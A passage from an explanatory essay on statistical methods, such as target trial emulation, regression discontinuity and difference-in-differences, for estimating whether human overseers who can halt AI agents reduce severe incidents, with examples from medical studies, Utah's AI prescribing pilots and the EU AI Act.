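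The later estimates are imprecise. The main one has a 95% confidence interval from −12.2 to 13.2 points, which includes the original gap. The earlier re-analysis is better evidence that adjustment worked, because its interval is narrower, from −2.1 to 7.0 points. Together they are reasonable evidence that good data can remove most of a large bias.

But Murray and Hernán had very good data. They had 39 facts about each man from the start of the trial, including his blood pressure, smoking, medical history and earlier pill-taking, and updates on most of these every four months for five years. Entries in the AI Incident Database contain nothing comparable.

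In all five 2018 models, most of the reduction came from facts recorded at the start. This suggests that researchers studying AI oversight should focus on describing firms and systems before deployment, which incident reports almost never do.

### What adjustment needs

The basic method of adjustment is to compare similar deployments and then average the results. In the stakes example, a researcher would calculate the rates of severe harm separately for high and low stakes, then average them with equal weight because each group has 1,000 deployments. The result is 11% without oversight and 5.5% with it, which is correct. The method depends on three conditions.

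The researcher must have measured everything that affects both who gets oversight and how much harm follows. In the example that is only the stakes, but in practice it would include maturity and probably much else. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* mentions appetite for risk, the size of the organisation and scrutiny from regulators. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for new researchers, warns that routine medical data often have incomplete information on lifestyle and disease severity. Press reports about AI are worse, because journalists write them to describe what happened rather than the firm's habits.

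Every group must also contain deployments both with and without oversight. If a law required an overseer for every high-risk system, full compliance would leave no high-risk systems without one for comparison. Better compliance would make the law's effect harder to estimate this way.

Finally, the measurements must be accurate. Suppose coders judge the stakes from news reports and mislabel a random 20% of cases. Adjusting for their labels gives severe-harm rates of 7.0% without oversight and 7.5% with it. Oversight would still look slightly harmful, even though it halves severe harm and the researcher adjusted for the right variable.

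Errors in judging a system's stakes would depend on how much harm occurred. A reader will probably call a chatbot high-stakes if it contributed to a death, but may call it low-stakes if it gave a wrong recipe. The label would then partly measure the harm itself, and comparing incidents with the same label would hide any harm that oversight prevented. Stakes should mean the harm the system could have done, judged from its purpose and permissions on the day before the incident.

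Maturity is hard to separate from documented authority, because its most visible signs, such as written policies, named roles and good records, are nearly the same thing. A researcher who used these signs to measure maturity would find few mature firms without documented authority to compare with those that have it. Size is easier to measure, but big firms can be badly run. Test results or audits from before deployment would be better measures, though outsiders rarely see them.

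### Adjusting for the wrong things

Adjusting for every available variable to guard against hidden differences can bias the estimated effect of oversight if some of those variables are consequences of oversight.

Adjusting for something that oversight itself changes can remove the effect the study is meant to find. Suppose a clerk reduces losses by halting a faulty agent after five minutes, when it would otherwise run for an hour. Comparing only incidents of the same length would show no benefit, because the clerk helps by shortening the incident. Adjusting for the number of people affected creates the same problem if oversight works by limiting that number.

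Adjusting for a consequence can also make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose a coin toss decides which of 2,000 firms get an overseer, and oversight has no effect on harm. Half the firms in each group have a faulty agent. Severe harm occurs at 10% of firms with a faulty agent and 2% of firms with a sound one, so the overall rate is 6% with or without oversight, and the simple comparison correctly shows no effect.

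Now suppose overseers log a warning about every faulty agent, while firms without overseers notice and log only a fifth of theirs. A researcher tries to make the comparison fairer by including only firms with no warnings. The remaining firms with oversight are the 500 with sound agents, and their rate of severe harm is 2%. The remaining firms without oversight are 500 with sound agents and 400 with faulty agents that nobody noticed, and their rate is 5.6%. Oversight therefore appears to prevent almost two thirds of severe harm, although it has no effect in this example.

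A variable can be both a consequence of oversight and a reason for it. Last month's warnings may result from last month's oversight and also lead the firm to watch the agent more closely this month. Ignoring them leaves confounding by indication, and holding them constant can cause the problems just described. Murray and Hernán faced a similar difficulty, because a man's health during the trial could affect whether he kept taking his pills. They gave more weight to men whose pill-taking was unusual for someone with their recent health, so that recent health no longer predicted pill-taking in the weighted data. Using this method to study oversight requires repeated measurements of each deployment, including deployments that never have an incident.

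### Which bias is larger

Firms can assign oversight by both stakes and maturity, and the result depends on how strongly each one influences which deployments get it. Suppose there are equal numbers of four kinds of deployment, and oversight again has no effect. The last three columns show the share of each kind that has oversight when firms respond mainly to stakes, equally to stakes and maturity, or mainly to maturity. In each of these columns, half of all deployments have oversight.

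| | Severe harm | Mainly stakes | Both equally | Mainly maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, mature firm | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| High stakes, other firm | 20% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Low stakes, mature firm | 1% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Low stakes, other firm | 4% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Severe harm with oversight** | | 9.6% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| **Severe harm without oversight** | | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.2% |

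Depending on the column, oversight that has no effect appears to nearly double severe harm, make almost no difference, or prevent more than a third of it. Someone who saw only the last two rows could not tell which column matched their situation. The middle column is nearly right only because the two biases happen to almost cancel, and they may not do so in another dataset.

Maturity makes oversight look good only if mature organisations use more of it, which seems likely for written policies. But Waymo had stopped using safety drivers on many of its cars while Tesla still had monitors, and experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps. Where maturity makes people confident enough to supervise less, it makes oversight look harmful, as high stakes do.

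The direction of the bias may be clearer within a narrow field. If robotaxis with monitors had milder crashes than driverless ones on the same roads at the same speeds, this would be fairly good evidence that the monitors reduce crash severity, because companies mostly use them on less proven cars. A record that combines robotaxis, chatbots and payment agents mixes several ways of assigning oversight, and nobody has measured how common each one is.

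## Emulating a trial of human oversight

Firms that appoint someone to stop an AI agent differ from other firms in how risky their agents are and how well the firms are run. These differences can bias comparisons, and researchers can add errors of their own, for instance by counting a firm as overseen before it had an overseer. Target trial emulation is a method for avoiding such added errors. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) recommends writing the protocol of the randomised experiment that would answer the question (the target trial), then imitating each part of it as closely as existing data allow. If the imitation succeeds, the result will match the trial's, apart from chance.

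### What emulation repaired in studies of hormone therapy

The best-known example is hormone therapy after the menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts that a 1998 analysis of many observational studies found 34% less coronary heart disease among women taking oestrogen with progestin. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of over 16,000 women, found 29% more heart disease among those assigned to the same combination (hazard ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63).

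The observational studies went wrong partly because they compared women who were already taking hormones with women who were not. The combination seems to raise the risk of heart attack soon after a woman starts taking it. Women who had a heart attack in those early months often never entered the studies as hormone users, so those who did enter had mostly tolerated the treatment already. A trial avoids this problem because it follows everyone from the day of assignment.

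*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, an observational study that had suggested protection. It treated the data as a series of trials, each comparing women who had just started the combination with eligible women who had not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up.

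The apparent protection disappeared without any new data. But both intervals include 1, so the emulation alone would not have established that the hormones cause heart disease. Hernán and colleagues suggest that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up largely explain the original disagreement with the trial.

A study of AI oversight could easily make the same mistake. Firms tend to withdraw an agent that causes a disaster in its first weeks. If a researcher compares agents that have had an overseer for a year with agents that launched last month, the overseen group will look safer even if the overseers do nothing, because it includes only agents that lasted at least a year.

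### A protocol for one question

Does giving a named person the authority and the means to halt an AI agent reduce severe incidents within twelve months of launch? This trial would answer the question:

| Part of the protocol | In the ideal trial |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Firms about to launch an AI agent that can pay money or change live records without approval for each action, and that have not yet given anyone authority to halt it |
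| Strategy with oversight | For twelve months, a named and trained employee with written authority and a tested halt button is on duty whenever the agent runs |
| Strategy without oversight | For twelve months, no named person has that authority and that button, and the firm keeps its other safeguards |
| Assignment | By lottery on the day of launch, with the firm knowing the result |
| Time zero | The day of launch, when the agent first handles real money or records |
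| Follow-up | Twelve months from launch, even if the firm withdraws the agent |
| Outcome | The first severe incident, meaning a death, a serious injury or a loss above £1 million |
| Contrast | The difference and the ratio between the two groups' twelve-month risks |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as assigned, then estimate the effect of keeping to each strategy for the full year |

**Eligibility.** To emulate this rule, a researcher needs a list of launches that includes the permissions each agent had on its first day. An incident database lists only deployments that went wrong, so using it as the study population admits firms only if they later have an incident. Hernán and Robins rule out criteria that depend on later events, because no trial could apply them at the start.

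**Strategies.** The protocol specifies one version of oversight because a looser definition would combine several different treatments. To identify systems that had this version, the researcher would need the policy as it stood at launch, the staff rota and a test of the halt button. Incident databases have no fields for these.

The strategy without oversight is a weak point because, as Hernán and Robins warn, confounding can be especially serious when the comparison is with no treatment. The study might be improved by comparing firms that have a halting overseer with firms that have a named person who reviews the agent's logs every week. Both kinds of firm cared enough to give someone the job, so they probably differ less in maturity. The study would then estimate the effect of being able to halt the agent compared with reviewing its work afterwards, which is a narrower but still useful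 question.

**Assignment.** Researchers with existing data cannot assign human oversight at random, so they have to adjust for confounders such as the stakes, the agent's test results before launch, any payment cap and the firm's earlier record. Press reports seldom cover these factors.

Medical researchers have far more data to work with. According to *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the basic patient record system at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has over 2,000 documented fields, while the AI Incident Database has four core fields. Li, Feng and colleagues also built an AI agent that assembles the patient groups for emulations. It got all the required outputs right in 95% of difficult test runs, once the researchers had clarified a requirement. Such tools could make emulation much less work, but they cannot recover facts that nobody recorded.

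In a trial, a firm becomes eligible, receives its assignment and enters follow-up at the same moment, called **time zero**. To imitate this, the researcher needs the launch date and the date the overseer's authority began. An incident entry gives the date of the incident but often omits the other two.

**Follow-up.** Researchers must track every deployment for the year, including those with no incidents. If an overseer halts an agent and the firm never restarts it, the harm this prevents is part of the overseer's effect. The agent should therefore stay in the study and count as having no further incidents. Treating it as missing from the day it was halted would leave out some of the benefit of oversight.

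An incident database is most useful for measuring the outcome, because it lists severe incidents. It includes only those that became public, so the researcher would also want insurance claims, court filings and company logs. People who do not know whether the firm had an overseer should judge the severity.

**Contrast.** The protocol can specify either of two effects to estimate. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of assigning an overseer at launch, even if she later resigns and is never replaced. The per-protocol effect is the effect of keeping the post filled all year. A regulator who can require an appointment but cannot check every month that the post is still filled will care more about the intention-to-treat effect. Estimating the per-protocol effect requires monthly data on who was on duty, which no incident database contains.

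The analysis is simple once the data exist, but it requires many deployments. If severe incidents occur in 2% of deployments without oversight and 1% of those with it, a study needs about 2,300 deployments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An incident database can't provide either percentage because it doesn't record the total number of deployments with and without oversight.

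Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, advise medical statisticians to decline data with an ill-defined time zero, missing confounders, or an observation process that depends on the outcome. Press-based incident records have all three faults. They could still contribute to an emulation, but somebody would have to assemble the rest of the dataset.

### Credit for the months before the overseer arrived

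Even with a full list of deployments, careless timing can produce a large false benefit. In this example, oversight has no effect. Two thousand firms each launch one agent without an overseer, and half of them plan to appoint one after six months. In the first six months, 10% of the agents have a severe incident, and in the next six, 10% of the remaining agents do. A firm withdraws its agent after a severe incident, so 100 of the firms that planned to appoint an overseer never do.

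A researcher looks back at the end of the year and counts a deployment as overseen if it ever had an overseer:

| | Overseer from month six | Never had an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 900 | 1,100 |
| Severe incidents in months 1–6 | 0 | 200 |
| Severe incidents in months 7–12 | 90 | 90 |
| Share with a severe incident | 10% | 26% |

The risk of a severe incident over the year was 19% both for firms that planned to appoint an overseer and for firms that did not. Oversight still appears to prevent 62% of severe incidents, because any agent that had one in the first six months was counted in the group without oversight. Epidemiologists call those six months immortal time, since none of the 900 overseen deployments could have had a severe incident during them.

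Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe a close medical parallel. Some studies compare lung cancer patients who have surgery within six months of diagnosis with patients who have none. They count patients who die while waiting for surgery in the group without surgery, which makes surgery look better than it is.

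Errors as large as the one in my invented example are not unusual. For one ovarian cancer treatment, Hansford and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 0.56 from an analysis with immortal time, and 1.12 (0.96 to 1.28) from an emulation that agreed with the trial. They also cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies, about three quarters of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned timing.

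Starting the count late causes a different problem, selection bias. *Target Trial Emulation Potential and Pitfalls* (Hubbard, 2024) explains both errors with a two-dose Covid vaccine. If researchers start counting at the first dose but define the vaccinated group by the second, they create immortal time. If they assign people at the first dose but start counting at the second, they create selection bias, because only people who received both doses remain. Similarly, a study that assigned firms at launch but ignored the first six months would leave out every early incident that an overseer prevented or failed to prevent.

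### Cloning, censoring and weighting

Firms often need time to hire and train an overseer, so a realistic strategy might be "appoint an overseer within six months of launch". If an agent causes a severe incident in month three and has no overseer yet, we can't tell which strategy its firm was following, because the firm's behaviour so far fits both this one and "run the agent for a year without an overseer".

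The usual remedy has three steps, which give the right answer in the example above:

1. **Clone.** The researcher makes two copies of each of the 2,000 deployments and assigns one copy to each strategy. The 200 early incidents count against both, because those firms had not yet departed from either strategy.
2. **Censor.** The researcher stops following a copy when its firm departs from the strategy. At six months, 900 firms appoint an overseer, so their copies leave the "without" group. The other 900 firms still running an agent do not appoint one, so their copies leave the "appoint" group.
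3. **Weight.** Each group has now lost half of its 1,800 remaining copies. The researcher counts each copy that is left twice, so the 90 later incidents in each group count as 180.

Each strategy ends up with 380 severe incidents among 2,000 deployments, or 19%, and the false benefit disappears.

Counting every copy twice works only because the firms that appointed an overseer were just like those that did not. In practice, near misses will probably prompt some appointments. If three quarters of the firms with several near misses appoint an overseer, only a quarter of their copies stay in the "without" group, and each of these must count four times to make up for the copies removed.

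The weights can correct only for recorded history. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that assuming this history is sufficient is often unrealistic in medicine, because falls, infections and cognitive decline change older patients' treatment and may be poorly recorded. Similarly, a manager's private loss of confidence in an AI agent could change how it is overseen without appearing in the records. Cloning also rules out an intention-to-treat analysis, because the two groups contain the same deployments on day one.

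A simpler alternative is to start a new trial every month. Each trial includes the agents still running without an overseer and compares the firms that appoint one that month with those that do not. In the example, the trial starting in month six would correctly find 90 severe incidents among 900 deployments in each group. Hansford and colleagues describe how this approach removed an apparent protective effect of statins (cholesterol drugs) against cancer. An earlier study had found 77% lower odds of lung cancer among long-term users, but the emulation found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02.

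But pooling these monthly trials can change which population the estimate describes. In *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials*, Wiener, Latour and colleagues (2026) simulated a treatment that worked better in mild disease than in severe disease. Patients who entered later trials were sicker, so the pooled result understated the effect on the original patients, with risk ratios up to about 19% too high. Reweighting the results to match disease severity at the start removed the discrepancy. Agents that have run for eight months without an overseer probably also differ from new ones, so a pooled estimate might not apply to a firm deciding at launch whether to assign an overseer.

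### Designs that start from the incidents

Following thousands of deployments for a year would be expensive when only one or two in a hundred will have a severe incident. In a case-control study, the researcher instead starts with severe incidents (the cases), draws a random sample of deployments from a register (the controls), and finds out how many in each set had an overseer.

In the earlier example, oversight halved severe incidents, from 20 among 1,000 deployments to 10 among another 1,000. The cases are therefore 10 deployments with oversight and 20 without. If the controls are a random sample of 200 from a register of all 2,000 deployments, they would include about 100 with oversight and 100 without. The ratio of overseen to non-overseen deployments is 10/20 among the cases and about 100/100 among the controls. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 0.5, the true risk ratio.

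The controls must come from the register because oversight had prevented so many of the mild incidents that might otherwise have been in the database. Using the database's mild incidents as controls would give a ratio of 2.5 (10/20 divided by 20/100), wrongly suggesting that oversight more than doubled the risk.

This design also saves work. The full study of 4,600 deployments would include about 69 severe incidents. With four controls for each, the researcher would need to investigate about 345 deployments in detail rather than all 4,600, though the estimates would be somewhat less precise.

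Its assumptions are demanding:

- The register must cover the deployments from which the incidents came. California's permits come close to this for self-driving test cars, but a list of volunteers would not do, since careful firms are probably more likely to join.
- Severe incidents must come to light equally often with and without oversight. If only half of the severe incidents at overseen deployments became public, the estimate in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.
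- The researcher must establish who had authority in the same way for cases and controls, preferably from documents that predate the incident.
- Confounding remains, so the researcher needs the same facts about stakes and maturity as in a full study.

For an incident on day 100 after launch, the controls should be deployments that were still running on their own day 100, and the researcher should record who had authority on that day. A firm that appointed an overseer in month six would then count as having none in month three, which would remove the immortal time. Hernán and Robins advise first defining the full follow-up study that the cases and controls come from, and then the trial that study emulates.

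A study can also compare the hours with and without overseers on duty within the same deployment. Suppose overseers at several firms are on duty for a quarter of the hours that the firms' agents run. If the overseers made no difference and every hour were equally risky, about 25 of every 100 severe incidents would begin while they were on duty. If only 10 did, the incident rate on duty would be a third of the rate off duty (10/25 divided by 90/75).

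In such self-controlled designs, a firm's general quality cannot explain the difference, because the same firm supplies both sides of the comparison. The researcher also needs only the rotas and the times of the incidents, not a register or data on uneventful deployments. This may be the most practical use of incident records for studying oversight, although the rotas would have to come from the firms.

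The comparison works only if the hours with and without the overseer are otherwise similar. An agent that pays most of its invoices during office hours has more chances to fail while the clerk is at her desk, so it would be better to count failures per payment than per hour. The records must also show when each fault began, rather than when somebody noticed it. The result measures the effect of having the overseer present, but it provides little evidence about the written policy, which also applies at night.

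Comparing the months before and after an appointment is more likely to mislead, because severe incidents lead to appointments. If 100 firms each have a usual risk of 10% a year and appoint an overseer straight after their first severe incident, they will have 100 severe incidents in the year before the appointments and about 10 in the year after. That is a 90% fall, even if the overseers have no effect. The comparison is sound only if incidents do not influence when firms appoint an overseer, and if the agent and its tasks stay much the same. Software updates make the second condition doubtful for most AI systems.

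### How closely emulations match real trials

Medical researchers have tested emulation on trials whose results were already known. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). The team registered each protocol before the analysis and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics.

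The emulated and randomised results correlated at 0.82, and in 66% of trials the emulation's estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the data could emulate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although the team drew this distinction after seeing the results.

Emulations vary widely in how closely they match their trials. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87. The unadjusted claims data gave 0.57 and the adjusted emulation gave 0.82, so adjustment removed most of the error. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the drug reduced the risk of the outcome (0.85), but in the emulation it appeared to increase the risk (1.13), with a confidence interval entirely above 1.

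The team also chose trials that claims data seemed able to emulate, which made agreement more likely. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, gathered 106 comparisons from 49 studies and found a correlation of only 0.58 between the emulated and randomised results, or 0.83 among the 62 closest emulations. On average, the emulations' estimates were neither higher nor lower than the trials'.

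That review is only loosely relevant to oversight. Drugs accounted for 93% of the comparisons, and the reviewers excluded behavioural and policy interventions because these are complex, depend on context and are hard to standardise. Human oversight of AI shares these features. The trial in the protocol above would probably be among those that observational data can imitate only loosely, at least until better records exist.

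Readers can judge how closely a study imitates a trial only if researchers describe the imitation. Hansford (2023) reviewed 200 studies that set out to emulate a trial and found that 57% did not describe the target trial's protocol and its emulation. The 2025 TARGET guideline addresses this problem. According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, researchers who follow its 21 items specify each part of the target trial, explain how they imitated it, and state the assumptions behind a causal reading. Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference* that *PLOS Medicine* now asks researchers to follow the guideline in new emulation studies. Researchers studying AI oversight could use the same checklist, and would have to state which parts of the trial they could not imitate. But a well-reported study can still be wrong, and Hansford and colleagues warn against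 using TARGET to score a study's quality.

Vart thinks the word "emulation" overstates what the method can do and prefers "approximation". Observational studies cannot reproduce random assignment or hide the treatment from the people who record the outcome. In one study, people who started statins were 46% more likely to receive a dementia diagnosis, and Vart suggests that more of them may have seen a doctor because they were concerned about side effects. Vart compares the results from loosely imitated trials to a coin flip. This seems too harsh, since those emulations landed inside the trial's confidence interval half the time, and a random guess would not. The underlying criticism is still right. Vart also agrees that the method has corrected serious design errors.

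The main limitation is unmeasured confounding. In the earlier example of mature and less mature firms, useless oversight appeared to prevent 57% of severe harm. Researchers who studied those firms with a perfect register, the correct launch dates and a full year of follow-up would still find 57% unless they also measured maturity. Yang and colleagues conclude that an emulation cannot by itself provide primary evidence for a treatment, and that researchers should also calculate how much unmeasured confounding would overturn the result.

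To check for confounding, Hernán and Robins suggest looking at an outcome that the treatment could not affect. If firms with an overseer for their payment agent also have 40% fewer injuries in their warehouses, where the agent does nothing, general carefulness probably explains part of their better record with AI. Finding no difference in injuries would be only mildly reassuring, because warehouse injuries and AI incidents may have different causes.

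They also suggest emulating the reverse trial, which would compare firms that keep a deployment's existing overseer with firms that remove her. If appointing an overseer and removing one both appear to reduce severe incidents, at least one of the comparisons is unfair. This could well happen with AI agents, because careful firms may be more likely to appoint an overseer, and firms may remove her once the agent has proved reliable.

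## Rules that change oversight at a threshold or on a date

Emulating a trial cannot remove unmeasured differences between firms, because the firms still choose whether to have an overseer. A regulation may remove that choice by requiring human review of every payment above a certain amount, or of every decision after a certain date. Researchers can then compare otherwise similar cases on either side of the threshold or date. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes using both kinds of rule to estimate how automation affects harm.

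### Cases just above and below a cutoff

Suppose the firm with the payment agent makes its clerk approve every payment of £1,000 or more. Fraudsters prefer large invoices, so the risk grows with the amount, and comparing all the payments the clerk checks with all the rest is misleading. The clerk seems to make matters worse, because 2% of the checked payments go to the wrong account, compared with 1% of the others. It is fairer to compare payments close to the threshold, since an invoice for £1,010 is hardly more tempting to a fraudster than one for £990. The figure is 3% for payments between £950 and £999 and 1% for those between £1,000 and £1,050, and the clerk is the most likely reason for the drop.

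This design is called regression discontinuity. If X is the size of the payment, c the cutoff and Y the harm, then:

effect at c = (average Y as X approaches c from above) − (average Y as X approaches c from below)

In this example, the difference is 1% − 3%, or −2 percentage points. Researchers usually fit a line to the cases on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

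The key assumption is that without the rule, average harm would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. This fails if people can choose which side of the cutoff they fall on. A dishonest supplier who knows the limit may split a £1,200 invoice into two of £600, or bill £999. A researcher can look for unusually many payments just under £1,000, and can check that facts fixed in advance, such as how long the firm has known the supplier, do not also change abruptly there. Harm should not drop at £800 or £1,200, where the rule changes nothing. The assumption also fails if something else starts at £1,000, such as the bank's own fraud check, and no test on the payment data would reveal that.

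Firms seldom follow such rules perfectly. If the clerk reviews 80% of payments just above the limit and 10% of those just below, the share she reviews rises by 70 percentage points at the cutoff. Dividing the 2-point drop by 0.7 gives a reduction of about 2.9 points for the payments she reviews only because of the rule. This estimate applies to payments of about £1,000 and may be a poor guide to payments of £1 million.

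Srivastava and Sah suggest looking for rules that require human review above a given risk score or transaction value. This is promising because a company's own logs would contain the amounts, the reviews and the uneventful payments that incident databases lack. They also suggest the EU AI Act's risk tiers, which seem much less suitable. The Act defines most high-risk systems by listing uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so systems have no score that could fall just below a cutoff. The Act does set a numerical cutoff for general-purpose models, at 10^25 operations of training compute, but crossing it brings duties such as model evaluation rather than human oversight of each deployment.

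### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review set by the number of patients (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample.

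Here a patient's place in the queue determines the type of oversight, as the payment's size did. Patients 95 and 105 probably have similar skin and habits, but only patient 95 needed a doctor's approval. Comparing patients on either side of the first cutoff could therefore show what approval in advance adds to review afterwards. The same comparison at the later cutoff could show what reviewing every case adds to reviewing a sample. Neither comparison could show what would happen with no doctor involved.

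Patients further back in the queue come later in the pilot, when the AI may have improved. Suppose doctors' approval makes no difference, and the share of unsuitable prescriptions falls steadily from 12% at the start to 10% at the 100th patient and 2% at the 500th. The average is then 11% for the first 100 patients and 6% for the next 400. Comparing those averages would wrongly suggest that approval nearly doubles the error rate. Comparing patients near the cutoff avoids this mistake, because the error rate is about 10% on both sides.

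That solution works only for gradual learning. If the company updates its software between two stages, the improvement will appear exactly at the cutoff. This could easily happen in Utah. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions there under a similar agreement, and one of its founders says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" in response to what reviewers find. There may also be a gap in time between patients 100 and 101. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), Nolla's first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight. If 100 people sign up in the first few days, patient 101 may have to wait most of a month.

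A bigger difficulty is that the cutoffs are not automatic. ABC News quotes the company as saying that each move to a new stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The rule therefore relaxes oversight only after good results. Suppose one patient in 100 has a serious adverse event, whether or not a doctor approves the prescription. About 37% of such pilots would get through their first 100 patients without one. Those pilots would move on and average four serious adverse events among the next 400 patients if they continued that far. Doctors' approval would appear to prevent every serious adverse event, although it had no effect. Comparing patients 95 and 105 would not help, because a pilot reaches patient 105 in the new stage only if patient 95 had no serious adverse event.

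Whether the results meet a target also depends on how the company counts agreement. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. These results would meet a 95% target only if the company used the second measure.

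Oversight also affects how many of the AI's mistakes people discover. In Nolla's final stage, doctors will review 10% of prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. If full review would find five poor prescriptions per 100 patients, reviewing the sample would find about 0.5, so the recorded number would fall by 90% with no change in the AI. Dividing the sample's count by the share of prescriptions sampled corrects this for errors that only review can reveal. Measuring harm to patients would require asking every patient the same questions at the same interval after treatment, whatever the stage.

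Utah's practice so far makes that doubtful. In an early update on Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because most outcome measures are not due until later phases. Delaying them is sensible for a cautious regulator, but outcomes first measured in the second phase cannot be compared across the first cutoff.

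The samples are also small. Detecting a fall in side effects from 10% to 5% would take about 430 patients in each group, and Nolla's first stage has 100 in total. A related pilot by the company Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, is somewhat larger. A briefing from the Utah Department of Commerce sets Legion's cutoffs at 250 requests reviewed in advance, with agreement above 98%, and another 1,000 reviewed afterwards, with agreement above 99%.

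Doctronic's figures give a rough idea of how much difference advance approval could make. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians wanted more information in 9% of those, or about 6.5% of all requests. In most of these, the second physician disagreed with the first. If doctors rarely stop a prescription, removing the approval requirement can change what patients receive only rarely, though the few prescriptions they stop may be the ones that matter. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so it had no cutoff to study.

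Accounts of the Nolla rules also differ. ABC News reports that two physicians approve each early prescription and that reviews take place at least weekly in the second stage, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports one physician and daily reviews. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets the parties amend the protocol in writing during its 12-month term. A researcher would need every dated version of the protocol and a log of software updates.

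### Changes before and after a date

When a rule starts on a date, everyone it covers changes at once, and nobody is just below the cutoff except in time. Researchers then look for a group that the rule does not cover. Suppose one country starts to require an overseer for AI agents and its neighbour does not, and count severe incidents per 1,000 deployments in the year before and the year after:

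| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the rule | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Country without it | 24 | 18 | −6 |

A before-and-after comparison would credit the rule with preventing 10 incidents. But agents also became safer where there was no rule, so the better estimate is −10 − (−6) = −4. This design is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, with the rule) − (after − before, without it)

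The two countries need not have started with equal rates. The key assumption is that without the rule their rates would have moved in parallel. Whether that means falling by the same number of incidents or by the same proportion can change the estimate considerably. The neighbour's rate fell by 6 incidents, or a quarter. If the first country's rate would also have fallen by a quarter without the rule, it would have reached 22.5, and the rule prevented 2.5 incidents rather than 4.

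Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, but a researcher can check whether incident rates in the place that adopted it and in its neighbour moved together in earlier years. She can also repeat the analysis as if the rule had begun a year sooner, which should give an effect of about zero, and test an outcome the rule could not affect. Legislators, like firms that appoint an overseer after a severe incident, often act when the rate is unusually high and about to fall anyway. The neighbour's rate, which had not risen in the same way, would show no similar fall, so the drop could be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

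Srivastava and Sah propose this design for places that require human involvement at different times. Their formula is:

H_ijt = β₀ + β₁(Treat_j × Post_t) + γ_j + δ_t + ε_ijt

H is the harm from deployment i in jurisdiction j at time t. γ_j absorbs lasting differences between jurisdictions, δ_t absorbs changes that affect all of them, and ε_ijt is the remaining variation. Treat × Post equals 1 only for jurisdictions with the rule, after it has started, so β₁ is the rule's effect, −4 in the example. Because the formula does not include automation, β₁ estimates the effect of the legal change, which may be very small if firms ignore the law or already had overseers.

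### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, were due to start applying in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Nobody can evaluate the duties yet, but researchers still have time to collect data from before they apply.

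Hiring systems will be subject to the new duties eight months before AI in medical devices, which allows a comparison inside the EU. This is better than no comparison group, but devices and hiring systems may follow different trends, and eight months is short for counting rare harms. Comparing Europe with other regions is also imperfect, because a company that redesigns its product for Europe may sell the same version everywhere. The other regions would then improve too, and the comparison would underestimate the rules' effect.

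The amendment postponing the rules to December 2027 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date. By then, many companies had presumably done much of the work. If they appointed overseers in 2026 and kept them, little will change in December 2027, so a comparison around that date would find a small effect even if the overseers are useful.

The human oversight duty also starts at the same time as duties on risk management, data quality, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. If severe harm fell by 30% relative to the comparison group, that would be the combined effect of all these duties, and no amount of data from those dates could show how much of it came from oversight. The combined effect may be enough for someone deciding whether to keep the Act, but it would not tell a company whether employing overseers is worth the cost.

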